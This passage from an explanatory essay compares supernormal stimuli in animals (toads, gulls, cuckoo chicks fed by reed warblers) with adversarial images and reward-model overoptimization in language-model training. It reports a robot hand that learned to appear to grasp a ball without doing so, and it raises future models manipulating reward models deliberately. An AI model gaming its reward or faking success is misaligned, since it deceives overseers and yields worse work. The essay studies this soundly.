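The reason may be that face cells respond to separate features. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* gives the example of the dark holes in a leather belt. To decide whether a picture shows a face, a person probably also uses the arrangement of the features, which may depend on many other cells. Bardon and colleagues accept that groups of neurons might represent faces as a category even if single cells do not. They add that testing whether the cells serve to detect faces would require interfering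 with their activity.

### Faces exaggerated too far

Caricatures are a useful test because researchers have measured their effects on both behaviour and the brain. Studies reviewed by Elson and colleagues found that people recognize caricatured faces better than accurate ones. Other experiments measured aftereffects, in which looking at one face for a while makes later faces look distorted in the opposite direction. More extreme faces produced larger aftereffects. In one study the aftereffect stopped growing once the face no longer looked natural, but in another, which varied the height of the eyes and mouth, it kept growing outside the natural range. The behavioural response to exaggeration therefore seems to depend on which feature changes.

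Elson and colleagues scanned nine people while they viewed increasingly distorted faces. Before the scans, participants had adjusted faces until they stopped looking natural. The researchers used the average of these settings as a boundary and showed faces one standard deviation of the settings inside it, on it, and one, three and six standard deviations beyond it.

The average activity of the fusiform face area did not rise consistently across the five levels of distortion. Activity did rise in regions that respond more to objects than to faces or scenes, especially for the most distorted faces. This may be because exaggeration adds curves, textures or outlines that those regions respond to more strongly. The pattern of activity in the right fusiform face area did become more consistent as distortion increased, so the region was still sensitive to the change.

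One explanation is that the face area's response had already reached its maximum, since even the mildest faces were distinctive. Another is that exaggeration excites some cells and suppresses others. If half the cells in a region gain 10 spikes a second and half lose 10, the average stays the same even though every cell has changed. This cancellation has a limit, because a cell cannot fire fewer than zero times a second.

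The study was small, and its participants watched for colour changes in a central cross rather than judging the faces, so it cannot show whether the most distorted faces were easier or harder to recognize. But it does show why responses can rise steadily in single face cells without rising steadily across a whole region.

### Changes that people barely notice

A person can easily tell the striped rod from a gull, but may barely notice an adversarial change to an image, such as the one that made a network label a school bus an ostrich. Such a mistake resembles an animal's response to a dummy only if the change also affects the animal.

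Early evidence on people was mixed. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often anticipate how a network would label strange images, including ones that looked like television static. But in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) found that agreement between people and networks was weak, and fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. They could also guess a network's label without seeing what it detects.

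Veerabadran and colleagues tested subtler changes to ordinary photographs. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph with no time limit. For example, a program had changed one version so that networks would rate it as more like a cat, and the other so that they would rate it as more like a truck. People had to choose the version that looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette. When no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, people chose the version altered towards the category they were asked about on 52 per cent of trials. A network that had not been used to design the changes did so on 85.3 per cent.

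The effect on people was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with larger changes. In other blocks of trials, people had to choose the version more like a truck, and their choices shifted accordingly, so a general preference for the clearer or less distorted version cannot explain the effect. People made few mistakes when they only had to name what an altered photograph showed, so the changes biased a difficult comparison without changing which object people saw.

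Larger changes can affect perception more if they are made with the right kind of network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks with and without adversarial training to shift photographs towards another of nine animal categories. People saw each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and chose a category. With the most effective adversarially trained networks, they chose the intended new category 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent expected by chance. Changes of the same overall size made with a network without adversarial training had no such effect.

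Gaziv and colleagues call these changes small because they are much smaller than the typical difference between two photographs and because random changes of the same size leave people's answers stable. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. The changes are still perceptible. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 numbers, they would shift each number by about 20 brightness steps, ten times the limit in the subtlest test by Veerabadran and colleagues.

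Nobody has yet established whether image changes too small to notice affect the human brain as models predict. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) tested such changes on models of human brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The researchers noted that the effect on real brain responses was unknown.

The latest result shows a limit to the success of adversarially trained networks. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images that two such networks labelled differently with high confidence, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image. Each of the four networks' labels matched people's choices on 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the images designed to test it. The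 majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time.

The four networks' scores had to average about 50 per cent, because every answer agreed with one network in a pair and disagreed with the other. But no network did much better than the rest, and one that judged the images as people do should have scored about as well as the human majority. Seventeen other adversarially trained networks, which had no part in generating the images, give a fairer measure of general agreement. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

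These findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues, who made limited changes to photographs. Reznik and colleagues searched a much wider range of generated images specifically for disagreements. Adversarial training penalizes a network's mistakes only on images close to its training photographs, so it has little direct effect on how the network responds to images further away.

### Which images are more like supernormal stimuli

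A photograph of a dog that people sometimes call a bird is a partly successful substitute for a bird, so it is more like the cardboard gull's head than the striped rod. To be supernormal, it would have to draw a stronger response from people than an actual photograph of a bird does. Images optimized for a single neuron or unit are closer to supernormal stimuli, because they are conspicuous and often produce a stronger response than the best natural image tested, but that response is in a cell or a network and not in behaviour. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* includes the same caution about its optimized image, whose fourfold predicted response does not mean that the model treats it as a face in the everyday sense.

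Caricatures currently have the best behavioural evidence, since people can recognize them better than accurate pictures. Another experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues could be adapted to test optimized photographs. People compared two versions of a cat photograph, one altered to look more cat-like to networks and the other less, and tended to choose the first. Adding the unaltered photograph would show whether people find the first version more cat-like than the original. The researchers would also have to rule out sharpening as the cause, since it could make any photograph look like a better example.

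The toad experiments are good evidence that partial cues can drive a response. Toads also turn more as a worm-like stripe gets longer, but the scans of exaggerated faces show that an increase in the responses of single cells may disappear when activity is averaged across a brain region. Adversarially trained networks fail on images very unlike photographs, which fits the claim that training had not penalized mistakes on such images. The naming tests support the claim that a response can lose its usual meaning, at least for human observers.

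## Cuckoo chicks and learned reward models

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something else that matters. Proxy exploitation requires a response, something that the response normally tracks, and a loss when the response stops tracking it. A gull that incubates a dummy egg wastes weeks, but a monkey whose face cell is excited by an evolved picture isn't harmed, because it still gets its juice. Let r be the strength of the response and v the value of what it normally tracks. For ordinary inputs, r and v rise and fall together. An input exploits the proxy if it keeps r high, or raises it further, while v falls.

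The incubating gull easily meets this test. Its sitting normally tracks the presence of a living egg, and it loses the time and heat it spends on a dummy. An image classifier also meets the test, but only because people supply two of the three parts. Its score for "bell pepper" tracks bell peppers because people labelled the training photographs, and a fooling image causes a loss only if somebody relies on the label.

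The neuron is the hard case because researchers still disagree about what a face cell's firing tracks. Even if the cell signals faces and an evolved picture makes it fire mistakenly, nobody has shown that the monkey loses anything. The loss is clear for the toad's prey-selective cells, since a toad that snaps at cardboard gets no meal. A neuron can therefore pass the test once researchers know which action depends on its firing and what the animal loses when it takes that action by mistake.

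### One chick that sounds like a brood

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs or chicks out and grows up alone. A pair of reed warblers, whose own chicks weigh about 10 grams at most, will feed a cuckoo chick until it weighs 50 grams or more. The warblers' feeding normally tracks the needs of their own young, but in this case they lose a whole brood and spend several weeks raising a cuckoo.

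In 1998 Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble studied how one cuckoo chick gets as much food as four reed warbler chicks. Its size alone did not explain this. When they put a single blackbird or song thrush chick, each about as large as a cuckoo chick, in a reed warbler's nest, the parents brought it only about as much food as they would bring a single chick of their own. The cuckoo chick's calls differed from those of the blackbird and thrush chicks much more than its size did.

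| Chicks in the nest | Calls per second |
|---|---|
| One reed warbler | 0.3 |
| One blackbird or thrush | About 1 |
| A brood of reed warblers | 3.6 |
| One cuckoo | 5.6 |

The researchers then placed a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick. When it played the calls of either a cuckoo or a brood of warblers, the parents increased their feeding to the rate they would give a cuckoo. Playing the calls of a single warbler chick at ordinary warbler nests did not change the parents' feeding rate.

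The cuckoo calls about one and a half times as fast as a whole brood, yet it doesn't get one and a half times as much food. In 1999 the same three researchers proposed that this is because reed warblers respond to both the total area of the open mouths and the rate of calling. A cuckoo's mouth is large, but smaller than four warbler mouths together, so the cuckoo has to call faster to compensate. Suppose that each warbler mouth counts as 1, the cuckoo's mouth as 2, and each call per second as 1. A brood of four making 3.6 calls per second then scores 4 + 3.6 = 7.6, and a cuckoo making 5.6 calls per second scores 2 + 5.6 = 7.6. The mouth values are invented, but they illustrate how an exaggerated cue can merely compensate for a weak one.

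Colour seems to matter less than biologists once supposed. A cuckoo chick's mouth is bright red inside, and many of them assumed that this made it a supernormal stimulus. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, reddened the mouths of some robin, dunnock and reed warbler nestlings. The parents gave these nestlings no more food than the others. This rules out a strong general preference for red mouths in these three species, but the experiment did not test mouth size.

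### Supernormal compared with what?

Whether a cuckoo chick is a supernormal stimulus depends on what it is compared with. Grim and Honza (2001), in *Does supernormal stimulus influence parental behaviour of the cuckoo's host?*, found that reed warblers brought more food to a cuckoo than to a single warbler chick of the same size. But reed warblers normally feed a whole brood, and Davies and his colleagues found that a cuckoo gets about as much food as a brood of four.

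The answer also changes with the cuckoo's age. The cuckoo outgrows an average brood at eight or nine days old. Over the next six or seven days, it receives roughly as much food as a brood gets in the 11 or 12 days between hatching and fledging. That is nearly twice a brood's average rate, although a brood also eats most in its last few days. Grim and Honza found signs that the host parents were struggling to keep up. The average length of the prey they brought increased as the cuckoo grew, then decreased once it had outgrown a brood, as if the parents had become less selective.

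Cuckoos exploit their hosts whatever the answer to this question. Even if a cuckoo received exactly a brood's share, its hosts would put in all the effort of raising a brood and raise none of their own young. In contrast, the male finches with painted parents sang most to exaggerated beaks but were not exploited, because they lost nothing by it.

Cuckoo calls do not increase feeding in every species. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played recordings beside the nests of barn swallows, which common cuckoos rarely use as hosts, and counted feeding visits during an hour of each recording and an hour of silence. Male swallows fed their chicks less often during cuckoo calls than during silence or swallow calls. Females did so only for calls from cuckoos that reed warblers had raised. The evidence is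 weakened because the cuckoo recordings were 3 to 6 decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, and the calls of a swallow-raised cuckoo came from one chick recorded on a phone. The paper's title also calls the sound supernormal although it lowered the response, which makes sense only if the term refers to an exaggerated cue. Tian and colleagues note that red-winged blackbirds, by contrast, fed their young more when they heard cuckoo calls.

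Reed warbler chicks don't call as fast as a cuckoo chick, even though fast calling works so well on their parents. One possible reason is that a chick in a brood of four would bear the whole burden of the extra calling but share the extra food with its siblings. A cuckoo has no nestmates, so it gets all the extra food. On this account, competition within the brood, which a cuckoo doesn't face, helps keep calling a reliable sign of need.

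### The limit on exaggeration

In a 2001 paper, Øistein Holen and colleagues modelled how far a parasite can exaggerate its signals. If parasites signal much more strongly than the host's own young, a host can use signal strength to identify them. Hosts that reject the strongest signals then leave more offspring than hosts that accept everything, and exaggeration no longer benefits the parasite. The parasite's signal must therefore stay below a threshold, which depends on how common parasites are.

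A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that rejecting a cuckoo saves a host half the value of a brood, because it may have time to nest again, and that rejecting its own brood by mistake costs the full value. If every cuckoo begs above some cut-off, rejecting all nests above it pays when

0.5 P > (1 − P) F,

where P is the share of nests with a cuckoo and F is the share of the host's own broods that beg above the cut-off. If 2 per cent of nests contain a cuckoo, rejection pays only when F is below about 1 per cent. With normally distributed begging, the cut-off is then 2.3 standard deviations above the average brood. In the Chinese reserve where Tian and colleagues worked, cuckoos parasitize 16.6 per cent of oriental reed warbler nests. At that rate F can be as high as 10 per cent, and the cut-off falls to 1.3 standard deviations. Cuckoos can therefore exaggerate more where they are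 rare.

Some reed warblers desert cuckoo chicks, but apparently not because of how strongly the chicks beg. Grim (2006), in *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host*, reports that Czech reed warblers abandoned 9 of 57 cuckoo chicks (15.8 per cent). To find out why, he swapped warbler broods of different ages, using both broods of four and single chicks, so that some parents had to feed chicks for several days longer than usual and others for a shorter time. If exhaustion caused desertion, parents with four chicks should have deserted more often than parents with one, and the reverse if they were reacting to a lone chick.

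Neither happened. When care was prolonged, parents deserted 3 of 13 broods of four and 3 of 14 single chicks. They deserted none of the 78 nests where care lasted a normal or shortened time. Grim concludes that the cue for desertion is the length of care. Six desertions are too few to rule out a moderate effect of brood size, but they fit the timing at cuckoo nests, where parents continued care for about six days after the chick had outgrown a normal brood.

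A time limit is an effective defence because a warbler chick fledges within 13 days, while a cuckoo chick cannot leave the nest before 16 or 17. The host doesn't need to recognize the cuckoo, and the cuckoo seems unable to grow faster. Parents deserted cuckoos at 14.6 days on average, about two and a half days later than warbler chicks. The cuckoo's begging may have delayed desertion, or its larger body may have kept it alive longer after the feeding stopped. The time limit may not have evolved as a defence, because hormones may fix the length of parental care even in populations without cuckoos. Grim says only a comparison of parasitized and unparasitized populations could test this.

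### When a score becomes the target

Many companies train language models with a reward model, a network that scores answers. People first compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Training then adjusts the reward model so that its scores r(a) and r(b) predict these choices, usually with the formula

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)])).

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, that corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers it. The company then uses the score as a target. In best-of-n sampling, the language model produces n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. The score corresponds to an animal's response to a stimulus. It normally tracks people's judgement of quality, and when it fails to, the loss is a worse answer.

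Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length to illustrate the problem. Suppose true quality is 6x − x², where x is the answer's length in hundreds of words. Quality is then 5 at 100 words and 8 at 200, peaks at 9 at 300 words, and falls to 0 at 600. A reward model trained only on answers of 100 and 200 words might learn the line 2 + 3x, which fits both lengths perfectly. At 600 words, it gives a score of 20 to an answer whose quality is 0. Optimization improves the answers up to 300 words and then makes them worse, while the score keeps rising.

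To measure this effect without paying for huge numbers of human judgements, Gao and his colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimized against a proxy and checked the gold score. To measure how far optimization had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities of its answers have not changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With d as the square root of the divergence, the change in the gold score closely followed

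R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β 0.2, the gold score would be highest when choosing from about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues devised this formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less steeply.

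Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both average zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

s × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)].

With equal variances, half of a high score is error, as in the earlier calculation for a digital twin's highest prediction. Quality is lower than the score, but it still rises with it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, for which the relation between score and quality no longer holds.

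Their gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out the mistakes people make. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. When people misjudge what they see, even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward the wrong behaviour.

### What more data can buy

Over-optimization also occurs in some newer methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of models trained this way. Correcting for length did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse, so evidently there were other misleading cues left to exploit.

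Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they could not say exactly how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit. If the qualities of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method can improve average quality by more than roughly

σ √(2 min{K, log(pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The formula resembles the one for the best of N photographs, because M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers.

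Further improvement therefore requires much more data. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. This 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, a line based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, against 57.1 per cent for a line based on M itself. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, so the results for this proxy hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies. All these tests used a fixed pool of answers rather than a newly trained language model, and the judge was again a model.

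The formula also suggests when to stop. The permitted divergence, K, should grow with log(pM), so a thousand times as many comparisons would justify raising K by about 7. If the company raises K further, it risks selecting answers for the proxy's errors, while a smaller K wastes information in its data.

They also prove that if each answer's score were its expected quality given the comparisons, the average score would equal the average quality, however hard anyone optimized. In their model, a proxy that scored answers this way would give average scores to those it had no information about. A real network instead extends the trend it has learned, as the straight line did for length and as gulls seem to do for egg size. Pessimistic methods are meant to prevent this by lowering scores where data are sparse. Other methods combine several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes.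 According to Aouad and colleagues, both approaches can lessen over-optimization. A 2023 study of combined reward models concluded that they reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

### Adaptation by hosts and by retraining

The cuckoo chick benefits by exploiting the warblers that feed it, and natural selection has favoured cuckoos whose calls obtain food. Optimization can exploit a reward model without benefiting anyone, because the program keeps whatever scores highest, and the company that runs it may get worse answers than it started with. Gao and colleagues judged the language models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could do so.

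An engineer can collect bad answers that the reward model scored highly, ask people to judge them, and retrain the model within days. Reed warblers' response to begging changes over generations, and they cannot reject strong begging without sometimes rejecting their own young.

Periodic retraining should help, according to Gao and colleagues' formula. If k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, the final gold score is

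R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 5, a single round gives 3.4 and four rounds give 4.8. Doubling to eight rounds adds only 0.7. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Retraining does not reduce the losses from random error, because these are part of α. Each round corrects mistakes that optimization has already reached, but optimization in the next round can reach others further out. Adversarially trained image networks have a similar limit, since they still respond differently from people to images far from their training photographs.

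The reed warbler's time limit works more like a limit on divergence than like retraining. It caps how much a begging chick can get but doesn't improve the warbler's judgement of the chick. When Gao and colleagues penalized divergence during reinforcement learning, the effect was much the same as stopping early. The time limit doesn't harm the warbler's own chicks, because they are always ready to leave before it takes effect, but a company that stops early may lose real improvements, because the proxy's score doesn't show when quality begins to fall.

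### A general account of proxy failure

Yohan John and colleagues proposed in 2023 that such cases share a mechanism, which they call proxy failure. They argue that whenever a system rewards or selects according to an imperfect measure of its goal, the resulting pressure tends to make the measure a worse guide to the goal. Their examples range from school tests to machine learning and ecology, and they stress that the failure is often only partial. Gao and colleagues' curves fit this description well, because optimization improves the answers before it harms them.

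The account fits the cuckoo less well. Selection on cuckoos favours calls that signal a brood's need less honestly. But selection on the warblers' own chicks may favour more honest calls, if excessive calling harms a chick more than its share of the extra food helps it. Whether a proxy gets worse therefore depends on who can influence it and how much doing so harms them, so it can't be predicted from a general pressure towards failure.

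Gao and colleagues use an older classification, by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, that separates the cases better. A proxy can fail because of noise, because inputs become extreme, because selecting for a correlated feature does not cause the desired result, or because another party manipulates it. Giant eggs are extreme inputs, and the cuckoo is a manipulator. Both noise and extreme inputs caused the 2022 reward models to fail. Different causes need different remedies. More comparisons reduce noise, for example, but do not stop a manipulator that can adapt.

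The cuckoo experiments support the claim that a few partial cues are enough, since a loudspeaker and one chick of the wrong species can stand in for a brood. They give less support to the claim that the response keeps rising outside its normal range, because the cuckoo's faster calling mostly makes up for its single mouth. Reward models support that second claim strongly. They also fit the explanation that training never penalized high scores for unusual answers. A similar explanation works for the giant eggs in Staddon's argument but not for cuckoos, because every warbler that raises a cuckoo loses its own brood, yet most warblers with a cuckoo chick still raise it. In both the cuckoo and reward model cases, the response clearly loses its usual meaning, and researchers can measure the harm in lost broods or worse answers.
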